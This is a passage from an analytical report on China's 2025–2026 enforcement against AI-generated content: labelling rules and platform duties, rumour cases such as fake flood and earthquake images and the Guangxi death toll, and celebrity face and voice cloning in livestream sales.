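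Embedded labels can also help investigators trace content. An investigator who finds a ProduceID can ask the service which account generated the file. Because Chinese platforms verify their users' identities, that account may lead to a named person even if someone else posted the file anonymously. This helps in fraud cases, but it would work equally well for identifying someone who made a political joke.

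### How platforms sort uploads

Platforms that publish users' posts have to check the metadata of each upload and then choose one of three notices. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, an English text of the measures, sets out the conditions, and the standard assigns a value to each:

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Value in the "Label" field |
|---|---|---|
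| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | AI-generated (confirmed) | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | May be AI-generated (possible) | 2 |
| Neither of these, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

When a user declares that content is AI-generated, the platform labels it only as "may be" AI-generated because it has no technical evidence and people sometimes misuse the setting, for instance by ticking the box on a genuine video to avoid trouble. The last category depends on software that estimates whether AI made the content. Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University quoted by Our Today, stressed that a platform should mark content as suspected if it has only inferred the content's origin with an algorithm.

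After choosing a notice, the platform adds its own name or code and an item number to the metadata. It must also give users a way to declare AI content and remind them to do so. Around the time the rules took effect, Bilibili told users about the labelling feature through announcements, site messages, pop-ups and explanatory videos, according to Yicai Global's *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*.

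If the software misses a synthetic video, viewers who are used to seeing labels may assume the video is real because it has none. The software could also flag a genuine video of a factory accident as suspected AI, and the company responsible could then use the label to dismiss the footage. The measures also prohibit forging labels, presumably because someone could add an AI label to real footage to discredit it.

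### From generation to repost

The duties pass from one party to the next. Suppose, for example, that Lin asks a video app for a clip of a snow leopard walking through a shopping centre.

1. **The app generates the clip.** The service must put a visible label in the opening frames and write the embedded label, with the value 1, its own name or code and an item number.
2. **Lin downloads it.** The service must make sure that the file keeps both labels. Lin may ask for a copy without the visible one, perhaps because she wants to add her own notice. The service can agree if its user agreement makes her responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record of who received the copy for at least six months. The embedded label stays in the file.
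3. **She crops the picture and cuts off the visible label.** Responsibility now lies with Lin. The measures prohibit "maliciously" deleting or hiding a label, so a crop made to fit a phone screen may be innocent, while one made to pass off the leopard as real is not.
4. **She runs the file through a tool that strips the metadata.** If she does this to hide where the clip came from, she breaks the same rule. So does the seller of the tool, because nobody may provide tools or services for malicious removal. Ordinary editing software may also drop metadata when it saves a file, so missing metadata alone does not prove bad intent.
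5. **She posts the clip.** Lin must declare that AI made it. The platform must check the metadata, which is now empty. If she declares it, the platform marks the clip as possibly AI-generated. If she says nothing but the platform's software recognises signs of AI, it marks the clip as suspected. In both cases it writes a new embedded label.
6. **Somebody else copies the clip to a second platform.** If the new metadata survives, the second platform can read it and does not have to rely on its own detection software.

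Step five is the weak point. If Lin doesn't disclose that the clip is AI-generated and the software fails to detect it, the snow leopard appears without a label. In that case Lin has broken the rules, but the video app hasn't. It is less clear whether the first platform has, because the measures require it to look for traces of AI but don't set a minimum for how many synthetic clips it must catch.

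When app stores review a new app, they must ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling. This can catch an app with no labelling function, but a reviewer who tests a few exports may not notice that the app leaves the label out of one file format.

### Penalties for missing labels

In *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, Li (2026) called the February action against 13,421 accounts the first major enforcement disclosed since labels became mandatory. Besides missing labels, the violations included invented stories, malicious fake incidents and impersonation of public figures, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

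The CAC published five groups of examples, which Merits & Tree's newsletter reproduces. Three of them would probably have faced action even with a label, since they involved cloned celebrities, invented fires and gory remakes of children's cartoons. The group closest to being only a labelling problem consisted of animal stories, such as a dog saving a baby at a high-speed rail station and another defusing a bomb. Most viewers would have taken these as light entertainment if they had been clearly labelled, but some people presumably believed the unlabelled versions.

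The last group helped other people remove labels. Accounts on Xiaohongshu shared a tool for removing watermarks from images made with Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. Shops on Taobao, Xianyu and Pinduoduo sold tutorials, software and removal services. The platforms penalised the accounts and took down the product listings. One seller can help thousands of users, so closing a shop may prevent more violations than closing the account of someone who posted unlabelled content.

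On 28 April, two days before it launched the campaign, the CAC named three AI generation tools: Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; the app Maoxiang; and the website Jimeng, known abroad as Dreamina. Reuters reported that all three belong to ByteDance. According to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), they had failed to label AI-generated content effectively, which the CAC treated as a breach of the Cybersecurity Law, the interim measures on generative AI and the labelling measures.

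The authorities summoned the companies, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible. They announced no fines and did not say which labels were missing. For a company of ByteDance's size, being publicly named may have been the main punishment. Fixing one of these tools could still do more than penalising thousands of accounts, because when a popular video editor leaves out the embedded label, every platform that receives its videos has to rely on declarations and detection software.

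A related drive on short videos, which overlapped with the campaign, better shows how platforms handle ordinary labelling failures. From May 2026 the CAC pressed platforms to label videos properly, including acted scenes presented as real life. Its examples were mostly staged, such as a performer dressed as a food courier who pretended to be a single father delivering meals with his child, and the CAC did not describe them as AI-made. In roughly two months, Xinhua reported, the main platforms removed more than 241,000 videos, acted against over 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, or about five times for every video removed.

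The February announcement included no such figure for corrected labels. If platforms treat AI videos similarly, the published removal figures omit most of the enforcement, and when a label is missing, the platform usually adds a small notice itself.

### How well the labels work

In the first four months, major AI services attached labels to more than 150 billion pieces of content, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). The main social platforms put prominent notices on more than 220 million items, or roughly one for every 680 labels. This gap does not show that platforms missed the rest, because most of the 150 billion were probably chatbot answers and drafts that nobody posted.

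Measuring compliance requires knowing how much AI content people posted and how much of it carried a label. A researcher could generate several hundred clips with popular tools, post them with and without their metadata, and count the notices that appear. The 150 billion figure shows that the largest services have switched on labelling, but not how often viewers see a label.

The evidence on whether labels affect what users believe is also limited. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that users' scepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 percent since the rules took effect, Xinhua reported. The article gives no sample size, measurement method or comparison group. AI-generated audio and video also became much more common in this period, with more than 2 billion clips produced in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. Users may have grown more sceptical because they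 had been fooled, and the labels may have had little effect.

A useful label makes people doubt synthetic videos without reducing their trust in genuine ones. More scepticism overall is not always an improvement, because viewers may now doubt both. To tell which has happened, the researchers would have to show people real and synthetic clips, with labels assigned at random, and compare how often they believed each kind.

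The same team reported that investigators in one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news took 12 hours to trace who was responsible, compared with an average of 72 hours before. Embedded labels could plausibly explain the difference, since the metadata identifies the generating service directly. But comparing a single case with an average provides weak evidence, because an easy case could have taken 12 hours under the old system.

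Tools and services for removing AI labels were still easy to find around the time of the February action. That month, Xinhua's reporters searched large shopping and social media sites and found basic removal tools for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands. Technical experts told them that sellers had moved beyond cropping and now clean the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre in Gansu, said that simply changing the file format can be enough to get past another platform's checks, because detection varies so much between companies.

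### The burden on honest creators

This trade supports the objection that labelling rules burden the people who follow them and do little to stop the people they target. An illustrator who uses AI for a background has to declare it and may lose viewers who dislike AI art, while a swindler can pay 9.9 yuan and post a file without a label.

Platforms have to look for AI content that users have not declared, so the measures do not rely on honesty alone. Xiaohongshu goes further by both labelling the undeclared AI content its software detects and limiting how widely it spreads, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). A creator who hides the use of AI therefore risks losing more viewers than one who declares it.

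Creators' incentive to label AI content depends on how many views they lose by labelling it and how often the platform catches unlabelled posts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a labelled post gets 80 percent of the views it would get without a label, and an unlabelled post that is caught gets 10 percent. Leaving off the label then gets more views on average only if the platform catches fewer than about 22 percent of unlabelled AI posts. If a label halves the audience, the platform has to catch about 56 percent before labelling becomes the better choice. The same pattern should hold in general, with platforms needing better detection as more viewers avoid labelled content.

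The calculation applies to people who want an audience and plan to keep their accounts. A scammer who needs a convincing video for only an afternoon cares little about future reach. To stop the scammer, the platform has to detect the video within minutes, before victims see it.

Open-source models make this harder. Anyone with a suitable computer can download one and generate videos on it, so there may be no provider to add either label. Foreign tools may not write the Chinese metadata fields. In those cases the first two steps of Lin's example don't happen, and the label depends entirely on the user's honesty or the platform's detection software. Officials have far more control over the sites that host such models than over copies already downloaded to personal computers.

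## Fabricated disasters and false news

False news is harder to police than a missing label because someone has to decide whether a post is untrue and, for the heavier penalties, whether its author knew it was.

The CAC's September examples of false information were four accounts, one each on Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu, Douyin and WeChat. Xinhua reported that together they had posted AI-generated disaster scenes and rescue footage, fabricated social news stories, spread superstition and used digital presenters to sell goods with false claims, which misled older people. The CAC did not say which account had done what, or which disasters the videos showed.

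The police publish more detail than the CAC. The Ministry of Public Security ran its own campaign in 2026, called Clean Internet, and released batches of cases that usually gave the offender's surname, home town and platform, and the wording of the rumour. The police punished people for AI fakes during the CAC's campaign but announced those cases separately.

### Invented news and digital presenters

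Invented social news often needs no picture. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* lists three widely shared false stories that the internet authority cited as warnings: a death rate of 5.2 percent among people born in the 1980s, a ban on food delivery in Guangzhou, and a fine of 1.4 million yuan (about $195,000) for a fruit seller who had no business licence. Exact figures and place names make a story sound as if somebody has checked it, and a chatbot can supply them in seconds.

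A digital presenter is a synthetic person who reads a script on camera. Software generates the face, voice and lip movements, so a seller can run a livestream all night without hiring anyone. If the presenter wears a white coat and recommends a pill for high blood pressure, viewers have no real doctor to ask, whereas those who doubt a celebrity's endorsement can look for a denial from the celebrity. An AI label only partly helps, because it shows that the presenter is synthetic but not whether the claim about the pill is true. Phase one of the campaign also covered digital people who give financial advice or answer medical questions, according to the notice translated by GMT8 Press.

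Superstition fits the category less well. A fortune-teller's prediction is often too vague to disprove, so officials who remove it are probably judging its values more than its accuracy. The April notice also listed AI fortune-telling as an illegal service.

### The child under the rubble

A magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck Dingri County in Tibet on 7 January 2025 and killed more than a hundred people. Within days, pictures of a small boy buried in debris, posted with captions about the earthquake, had drawn tens of thousands of shares, comments and likes.

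The police saw signs of AI generation in the pictures and traced them to a short video from 18 November 2024, seven weeks before the earthquake. The video's author had said it was AI-generated. According to Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link*, a user in Qinghai, which borders Tibet, had linked the pictures to the earthquake, and local police put that user in administrative detention. Newsgd mentions no penalty for the video's author.

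Fact-checkers reached the same conclusion. The Taiwan FactCheck Center counted six fingers on the boy's left hand and ran the picture through a detection tool, which rated it as possibly AI-generated. It also cited Jiaozhen, a Chinese fact-checking service, which had traced the picture to a Douyin account that posted mostly AI images and had named the boy Little Potato.

The date is the best of these clues. Newer image generators seldom produce extra fingers, and detection tools make mistakes, but a picture from November cannot show an earthquake in January. Tracing the sources also showed that three genuine photographs circulating with the boy's picture came from earlier earthquakes, in Sichuan in 2008, Qinghai in 2010 and Nepal in 2015. Abrar's *Old and AI-generated images circulated following Tibet earthquake* discusses the spread of the boy's picture on Facebook, where Chinese police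 cannot simply order its deletion.

### The flooded park in Sichuan

On 23 July 2026, police in Meishan's Pengshan district came across a short video during a routine online patrol. It showed streets, cars and houses under water, with a caption about flooding at the Maohe ecological park. Local people were already sharing it. Officers drove to the park and found the river calm and the roads intact.

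They soon identified the author, a local man surnamed Li. He had photographed the park, uploaded the photograph to an AI app and typed in a description of a flood. He posted the result with a Pengshan location tag and told people in the comments that it showed the park. CCTV News' *AI生成视频拼接虚假场景* (2026) reports that the police ordered him to delete the post and gave him an administrative penalty, which it does not specify.

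Most flood rumours that summer used simpler methods than AI. Of the 15 cases the ministry published on 10 August, only three involved AI. In an earlier batch of 20, listed in People's Daily's *打击编造传播涉汛等网络谣言 公安部公布20起典型案例* (2026), at least six did. Legal Daily's *公安部公布20起涉汛网络谣言违法犯罪典型案例* (2026) called AI video one of the main methods in that batch. Many of the other cases reused footage of old or distant floods, or made a claim in words alone. As with the CAC's examples, the proportions are only a rough guide.

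AI gave Li an advantage over people who recycle footage. A search can often find the original of an old clip, and residents may notice that the shops don't match the place. Li's picture showed the right park and wasn't taken from an earlier flood video, so someone had to go to the park to check it.

### What counts as false information

The April notice covers four broad kinds of false information:

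- rumours about politics, public policy, people's livelihoods, international relations and emergencies
- invented causes, details or developments added to a real event
- fake announcements or news in the name of Party bodies, government agencies or news media
- unverified or plainly unscientific claims in fields such as medicine, law, finance and education

Fake announcements can do harm quickly because people act on them. Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026) describes two cases from Guangdong. A man in Shenzhen used AI to doctor the city's safety notice about deliveries during a typhoon, and a man in Qingyuan generated notices that schools and businesses would close. People who recognize such a notice as fake may also ignore a genuine one later.

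The clause on professional advice is much looser. "Plainly unscientific" would cover a video that tells diabetics to replace insulin with vinegar. "Unverified" could also cover a doctor's early report of an unusual cluster of pneumonia, which nobody can verify yet. The translated notice does not specify who must verify a claim or how strong the evidence has to be.

A false claim that real footage is AI-generated can also be treated as a rumour. Police in Yangzhou acted against a man who said a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). That case was one of 14 about harm to businesses. In another, a man in Henan had used AI to fake a car crash.

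### From a deleted post to a criminal charge

A platform, the police and a criminal court can all punish someone for the same post, but the police must establish more than the platform, and the court more than the police. Xinhua's *公安机关持续严厉打击编造传播涉汛等涉灾网络谣言，公布15起典型案例* (2026) reproduces the two provisions that the police rely on, Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law and Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law. The first column below is based on the 2020 Provisions and the platforms' user agreements.

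| | Platform penalty | Police penalty | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsity | The platform judges that the post breaks a content rule | A rumour or a false report, for example of a danger, epidemic or disaster | An invented danger, epidemic, disaster or police alert |
| Intent | Not required | The person acted intentionally | The person invented the report, or knew it was false and spread it intentionally |
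| Disorder | A risk is enough in practice | Disturbance of public order | Serious disturbance of social order |
| Usual penalty | Warning, restrictions, suspension or closure of the account | 5 to 10 days' detention and possibly a fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140) | Up to 3 years in prison |
| Other range | None | In minor cases, up to 5 days or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan | 3 to 7 years if the consequences are serious |

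Police can impose administrative detention as a punishment without a trial. Criminal detention means holding a suspect during an investigation, and it does not always lead to a conviction. The maximum police fine has doubled from 500 yuan at the time of the Tibet case to 1,000 yuan, but this is still a much lighter penalty than a week in detention.

In theory, the seriousness of the disorder determines whether a case is administrative or criminal, but that distinction is hard to see in the published cases. CCTV News' *编造传播涉汛涉灾谣言，4人被刑拘，23人被行政处罚* (2026) covers 25 cases in which the police criminally detained four people and gave 23 others administrative penalties, while platforms banned the accounts involved. One of the four, a Guangzhou user surnamed Peng, had reposted flood footage from an earlier year with a caption about heavy rain and a view of the sea from the front door. Other people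 who passed off old or distant floods as local ones received only administrative penalties. The ministry used almost the same sentence about public panic and disrupted flood relief for both groups, and it gave no measure of the panic or the disruption.

In one case from the ministry's November batch, a user surnamed Ma generated a video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie, a famous tourist site, breaking apart as people fled. According to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026), the video caused public panic and the police took "criminal compulsory measures", a term that covers detention but also milder steps such as bail.

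### Three posts

Li's fake flood video meets most of the tests. The scene was false, and the location tag and his replies in the comments are good evidence that he meant to mislead people. The evidence of disorder is weaker. A police officer told CCTV that such a post could very easily cause panic, but the broadcaster described only sharing and discussion. A platform could delete the video on this evidence, but prosecuting Li should require much more.

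Suppose a resident whose street floods every summer posts a satirical AI clip of gondolas in an underpass, with a visible label and a caption announcing the city's new canal district. The resident isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a police case should fail on intent. But neither of the two articles contains an exception for satire, so the resident has to rely on the officer recognising it. A platform could still remove the clip, because its duty to resist harmful content applies whether or not the content is false. If somebody else cuts off the label and presents the clip as news, the blame should move to that person, as it did in the Tibet case.

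True reports that officials have not yet confirmed are the hardest posts to judge. For example, a worker might hear an explosion at a chemical plant, see two bodies and write about them before any official has spoken. Because the report is true, it is neither a rumour under Article 29 nor a crime under Article 291-1. But the platform has to decide what to do with it within minutes, when it looks much like a fabricated one, and the worker may have no proof if the police ask for it.

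On 8 July, a man surnamed Cheng was passing a housing estate in Daye, Hubei, just after severe weather there, when he heard that a nine-year-old was still missing. He posted a video on Douyin saying so, without checking, and it had more than 8,000 views before it was deleted the next day. The story was untrue, and the police detained him for three days, according to China.com's *网民制作发布汛情虚假视频被刑拘* (2026). Whether his post was lawful depended largely on luck, because the same post would have been lawful if a child had really been missing, even though Cheng would have known no more than he did.

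The ministry's list of 25 cases appears to include the same post, with identical wording and a user surnamed Cheng in Huangshi, the larger city to which Daye belongs. In the ministry's version, carried by CCTV News, Cheng fabricated the claim to gain followers, while in the local account he repeated hearsay. If the two are the same case, the national summary presented carelessness as fabrication, a distinction that the word "intentionally" in Article 29 is supposed to preserve.

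### The Guangxi death toll

The main objection to rumour rules is that they can suppress true reports, particularly when officials use their own figures to decide what is false. The July 2026 floods in the southern region of Guangxi are a recent example.

The Liulan reservoir in Hengzhou, a city administered by Nanning, burst on 6 July during Typhoon Maysak. The next day officials reported four dead and eight missing, all in Hengzhou, according to Xinhua's *4 dead, 8 missing after torrential rain hits south China's Guangxi* (2026). Xinhua's *Floods in south China's Guangxi leave 39 dead, 9 reportedly missing* (2026) put Guangxi's death toll at 39 by 9 July, including 26 from the Liulan breach. The toll then hardly changed for weeks, and on 28 July Liu (2026), in *China turns to public for help in deadly dam collapse probe*, still gave at least 26 known deaths from the dam.

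On 10 August the police ministry publicised its case against a man surnamed Huang, from Zhongshan in Guangdong. He had written on WeChat that many people had died in the Hengzhou flood and that officials were not making it public. He added that more than a dozen had died in one village where officials reported no deaths. The police treated both statements as fabricated and gave him an administrative penalty.

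Eleven days later the authorities announced 159 dead and 10 missing in Nanning and Guigang. Breaches of the Liulan reservoir and a second reservoir, Yunbiao, had killed 107 people, according to *Typhoon-triggered flooding leaves 159 dead, 10 missing in Guangxi* (张, 2026). The earlier figure of 39 had left out about three quarters of the deaths. AP's *A month after Typhoon Maysak, China reports 159 dead and 10 missing* (2026) notes that officials often revise a toll within days, but this revision took more than a month.

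Huang was right that many people had died and that the public count did not include them, though he may have been guessing. It is unclear whether officials were hiding the deaths. They had said on 9 July that they were still identifying victims, and they attributed the final count to door-to-door enquiries and police cross-checks. The police summary gives no evidence against Huang's claim about the village and no date for his posts, so an outsider cannot tell what the authorities knew when he wrote them.

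Four Hengzhou residents were penalized for posts about deaths in a supermarket. One post put the number at no fewer than 200, which was certainly wrong because it exceeded the final toll for both cities. The lower claims, of dozens or more than 40, are harder to assess because the announced toll has no separate figure for the supermarket.

The central government's investigators set up a telephone line and a postal address on 24 July for the public to send them information, according to Xinhua's *国务院成立广西六蓝水库“7·6”溃坝灾害调查评估组* (2026). The day before, the police ministry had publicised a penalty for a woman in Guangdong who wrote that bodies covered a sports ground and that news outlets dared not report it. A Hengzhou resident with a list of missing neighbours could send it to the investigators, but might reasonably have been afraid to post it online.

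### The case for speed

Officials say that false reports hamper flood relief, and some cases support this. In Qinzhou, also in Guangxi, a message claimed that the whole city would lose power at 5 p.m. on 6 July. China.com reports that people began panic buying and the police detained the author for seven days. In Qinghai, a man sent his wife an AI-generated picture of himself appearing to attempt suicide in the Yellow River, and the police launched a full emergency search. OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that the police detained him.

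In both cases, a delay of a few hours would have made the response nearly useless. This is a good argument for acting before all the facts are known, especially against posts that tell people to flee, stock up or stay at home. The argument is weaker for claims about death tolls, since an exaggerated toll seldom leads anyone to act wrongly.

Removing posts quickly also makes mistakes more likely. A platform does little harm if it wrongly deletes a clip of a courier in a storm, but people may die if it deletes a resident's warning that a dam upstream is giving way. The platform could reduce that risk by labeling such warnings as unconfirmed, slowing their spread and passing them to the emergency services.

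A correction can be just as quick as a deletion. Qinzhou's power supplier answered the blackout rumour through its official channels, which helped readers who had already seen the message more than deleting it would have. Once the panic is over, detention can only deter future authors, whether they have an AI app, as Li did, or have heard that a child is missing, as Cheng had.

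## Impersonation by face and voice cloning

The main legal question with a cloned face is whether the person agreed to it, whereas officials who police rumours have to ask whether a claim is true. Even if a cream works, a seller can break the law by advertising it with an actress's face copied without her consent.

In September, the CAC cited four accounts as examples of impersonation, one each on Douyin, Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat. Xinhua reported that the accounts had swapped faces and voices to pose as public figures, generated pictures and videos of vulgar dances, embraces and kisses, and used the attention for marketing. The CAC did not name the public figures or the products.

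On 6 November, the CAC announced that platforms had removed more than 47,000 items and acted against 3,961 accounts over AI impersonation of well-known people. It also published a new list of 14 accounts, which Xinhua carried. Seven had promoted goods with cloned faces or voices, or with pictures of celebrities' relatives. Two WeChat accounts had spread made-up stories, such as a claim that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease. Four, posing as celebrities, had posted opinions and life stories in the first person to gain followers. One Kuaishou account had posted vulgar dances, two months after the CAC singled out the same practice.

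### How the cloning works

Face-swapping software puts one person's features on another person's moving head. A typical system works in four steps:

1. It finds the face in each frame of a video and marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. From a photograph of the celebrity, it computes a list of numbers that captures what makes the face recognisable. From the performer in the video, it takes the expression, the angle of the head and the lighting.
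3. A neural network draws a new face that combines the celebrity's features with the performer's expression.
4. The software blends the new face into the frame, adjusts the skin tone and moves on to the next frame.

Voice-cloning software turns a recording into numbers that describe the speaker's pitch, tone and accent, then produces new speech that matches them. A seller can type a script for the clone to read, or talk into a microphone while the software changes the voice live. Live conversion also works in phone calls.

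Cloning a face or voice takes much less material than it used to. Zhang Wu (2024), in a presentation for IIFAA, a Chinese industry alliance on identity checks, dates the first face-swapped video on Reddit to 2017 and the spread of ready-made tools to 2018. Users of those early tools typically had to collect hundreds of pictures and train a model for many hours. Current systems have already been trained on so many faces and voices that one clear photograph and a few seconds of speech can be enough for a rough clone. More footage still helps, especially if it shows side views and unusual expressions. Television actresses have hours of footage online, as do people who post videos of themselves every week.

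### False matches and missed clones

Platforms use the same kind of numbers to check uploads against every entry in their face and voiceprint libraries. The software reports a match if two sets are close enough. The platform still has to find out whether the clip is synthetic and whether the account has permission to use it.

The software can falsely match a stranger to somebody in the library. It can also miss a clone, perhaps because the face is turned away or the seller has altered it slightly. Tencent, which owns WeChat, lists such altered likenesses among the five methods it found sellers using in October 2026.

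A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two errors are connected. Suppose a library holds 10,000 public figures, and a platform receives 1 million videos a day, each with one face. Of these videos, 2,000 show clones of people in the library. The software mistakes one person for another once in 10 million comparisons and recognises 90 percent of the clones. Each video requires 10,000 comparisons, so about one video in 1,000 produces a false match. The other two rows each change one assumption.

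| Setting | False matches a day | Missed clones a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people in the library | about 1,000 | 200 |
| Same library, stricter threshold (one error in 100 million comparisons, 75 percent of clones recognised) | about 100 | 500 |
| 100,000 people in the library, original threshold | about 10,000 | 200 |

The last row shows why such libraries work better for celebrities than for everyone else. Each person added creates another chance of a false match, so a library of the whole population would produce far too many at any useful threshold. An ordinary person whose face appears in an advertisement will usually have to find the advertisement and complain.

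Makers of AI video tools can also prevent clones by refusing to animate photographs of known people. In February 2026, after complaints from Hollywood, ByteDance promised safeguards against celebrity deepfakes in Seedance 2.0, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026). Such safeguards don't help with open-source models.

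### The cloned livestreams of Wen Zhengrong

In early November 2025, the actress Wen Zhengrong appeared to be hosting three livestreams at once, in different outfits and with different products. *Deepfakes Are Turning Celebrity Images into Scams; It's Time to Fight Back* (Wang, 2025) reports that she confronted one of the clones at three or four in the morning, asking who she herself was if the host was Wen Zhengrong. The stream immediately blocked her.

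Jiang (2025), in *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control*, reports that some sellers cut up Wen's old videos and screen recordings, while others ran footage of her earlier livestreams through AI software that also changed the voice. Her staff said that certain merchants needed only a short extract and the AI functions in a video-editing app. Such clones are difficult for detection software because much of the picture may be real footage of Wen, and the false part is what she seems to be selling.

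Her team reported about 50 accounts in one day. Platforms closed some of them, but others soon came back in a new form. The team had to preserve evidence for each complaint, while a merchant could simply open another account. Some sellers complied with the labelling rules only nominally, hiding the AI label in a corner or covering it.

Douyin said it had acted against 11,000 creator accounts and taken down 6,700 products since starting a drive against celebrity impersonation in October. It said it had also removed more than 10,000 videos that faked Wen's face or voice for marketing. Li Liang, a deputy president of Douyin Group, denied that the livestreams had run on Douyin. Fake videos of Wen had clearly appeared there, but Jiang does not identify the platform that hosted the livestreams.

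Douyin's penalties included freezing the proceeds of sales. That probably deters sellers more than losing an account, which they can replace for almost nothing. Local regulators can also confiscate profits. In an earlier case, Douyin banned more than 1,000 accounts that had impersonated the supermarket founder Yu Donglai, and authorities in Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan (about $21,000) and confiscated its illegal gains. OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025), another machine-written summary, reports the fine.

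### A friend on a video call

People deceived by a cloned friend can lose far more than customers of a fake celebrity, who usually lose the price of a cream or a supplement. Reuters reported that in a 2023 case from Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, a swindler used face-swapping software to pose as a man's friend on a video call and said he needed a deposit for a bid. The victim transferred 4.3 million yuan (about $622,000) and discovered the fraud when his real friend knew nothing about it. The police recovered most of the money.

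A library of celebrities' faces could not have prevented this fraud, because the friend was not famous and the clone appeared in a private call that no moderator was watching. Zhang Wu's presentation covers a related attack on identity checks, in which the attacker feeds an app a synthetic video stream in place of the phone camera's picture. Phone makers can make this attack harder by having the camera hardware prove where the picture came from. Calling the friend back on a known number is simpler for a victim and works however good the clone is.

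The targets of the CAC's 2025 campaign included fraud by people impersonating a victim's relatives and friends, according to The Next Web. The April 2026 notice's impersonation clause, as translated by GMT8 Press, focuses on public figures, the defamation of others, and the dead. That focus suits a campaign aimed at public posts, but it leaves out fraud by impersonating relatives and friends, which can cost victims the most money.

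### What platforms and regulators removed

Official and company figures for impersonation cover very different things. The table combines Douyin's 2025 figures with Tencent's notice and two later Douyin notices, which Beijing News and Guizhou's television station reproduced. The CAC's 2025 total for accounts comes from China Daily, and its total for items comes from CADE's *China targets AI deepfakes in live-streams*.

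| Announcement | What it covers | Accounts | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin, November 2025 | Celebrity impersonation for sales | 11,000 | over 10,000 videos of Wen alone |
| CAC, 14 November 2025 | Impersonation in livestream sales | over 11,000 | over 8,700 |
| Tencent, 19 October 2026 | AI impersonation for sales | 78 closed, 72 muted | over 4,800 |
| Douyin, 23 October 2026 | Five kinds of fake persona, including AI clones | over 20,000 | over 47,000 |
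| Douyin, 28 October 2026 | AI-driven "malicious marketing", including AI clones | 507,000 | 1.135 million |
| CAC, 6 November 2026 | AI impersonation of public figures | 3,961 | over 47,000 |

The CAC's totals for November 2025 cannot be a full national count. Its account total was about the same as Douyin's alone, and its item total was lower than the number of fake Wen videos Douyin had already removed. The fall from 11,000 accounts in 2025 to 3,961 in 2026 therefore does not show that impersonation became rarer.

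Douyin's count of 507,000 accounts in one month is about ten times the phase-two total for all platforms combined, but most of those cases probably did not involve cloning. The notice also covers mass-produced blessings and horror stories, and a low score in Douyin's points system can lead to a mild penalty.

### Consent in Chinese law

The Civil Code, in force since 2021, defines a portrait as any image from which others can identify a specific person (Article 1018). Article 1019 prohibits making or publishing a portrait without the person's consent and expressly covers forgery by information technology. Article 1023 extends the protection to voices. In two cases described by China Daily, courts ruled for an actress whose face had been used without permission and for a voice-over artist whose voice had been imitated with AI. The actress won an apology and compensation.

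Cloning can also constitute fraud or defamation under the Criminal Law, or unfair competition, because a seller who uses a star's face benefits from the star's reputation, according to Wang Jun, a Beijing lawyer interviewed by Legal Daily. Police in Datong put a man surnamed Xing in administrative detention for using a digital likeness of the chair of the Kuomintang, Taiwan's main opposition party, to sell goods, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention* (2026).

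The Civil Code mostly helps people after they have been harmed. The deep synthesis provisions, which the CAC and two ministries issued in November 2022, put a duty on the companies that provide the tools. Under Article 14, an app that edits faces or voices must prompt its users to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use rather than to general terms of service. But the article requires only the prompt, so an app can still generate the clone if a user falsely claims to have permission.

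Draft rules on digital virtual humans would go further. The CAC published them on 3 April 2026 (Li, 2026, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*). They would ban building a digital human with a person's face or voice without that person's consent, and they also cover what happens when someone withdraws consent. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, explains that the draft divides duties among technical suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that spread the content. Final responsibility would fall on whoever actually controls the digital human, which would make it harder for a merchant to blame the software company.

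The consultation on these draft rules closed on 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), and in August Chen was still urging officials to adopt them soon. The CAC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so the campaign had to rely on the older rules.

Even if an actor licenses a digital double for only one drama, it may later appear in an advertisement or a love scene. The Lowy Institute's *Losing face* recommends that licences specify the permitted uses and their duration, prohibit sensitive uses, and perhaps require new consent or further payment if commercial use continues.

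### Parody

The Civil Code has no exception for parody. Article 1020 lists uses of a portrait that need no consent, such as news reporting, teaching and protecting the public interest. A satirist could argue that mocking a powerful person serves the public interest, but during the campaign a platform is unlikely to wait for a court to rule before removing the content.

Labeling a clip as synthetic does not solve the problem either. Viewers are not deceived, but the star still hasn't agreed to appear in it. The performers' committee of a national broadcasting federation declared in 2026 that marking a clip "non-commercial" or "derivative work" creates no exemption, Sixth Tone reports. The committee represents performers and cannot make law, but its statement fits the text of Article 1019.

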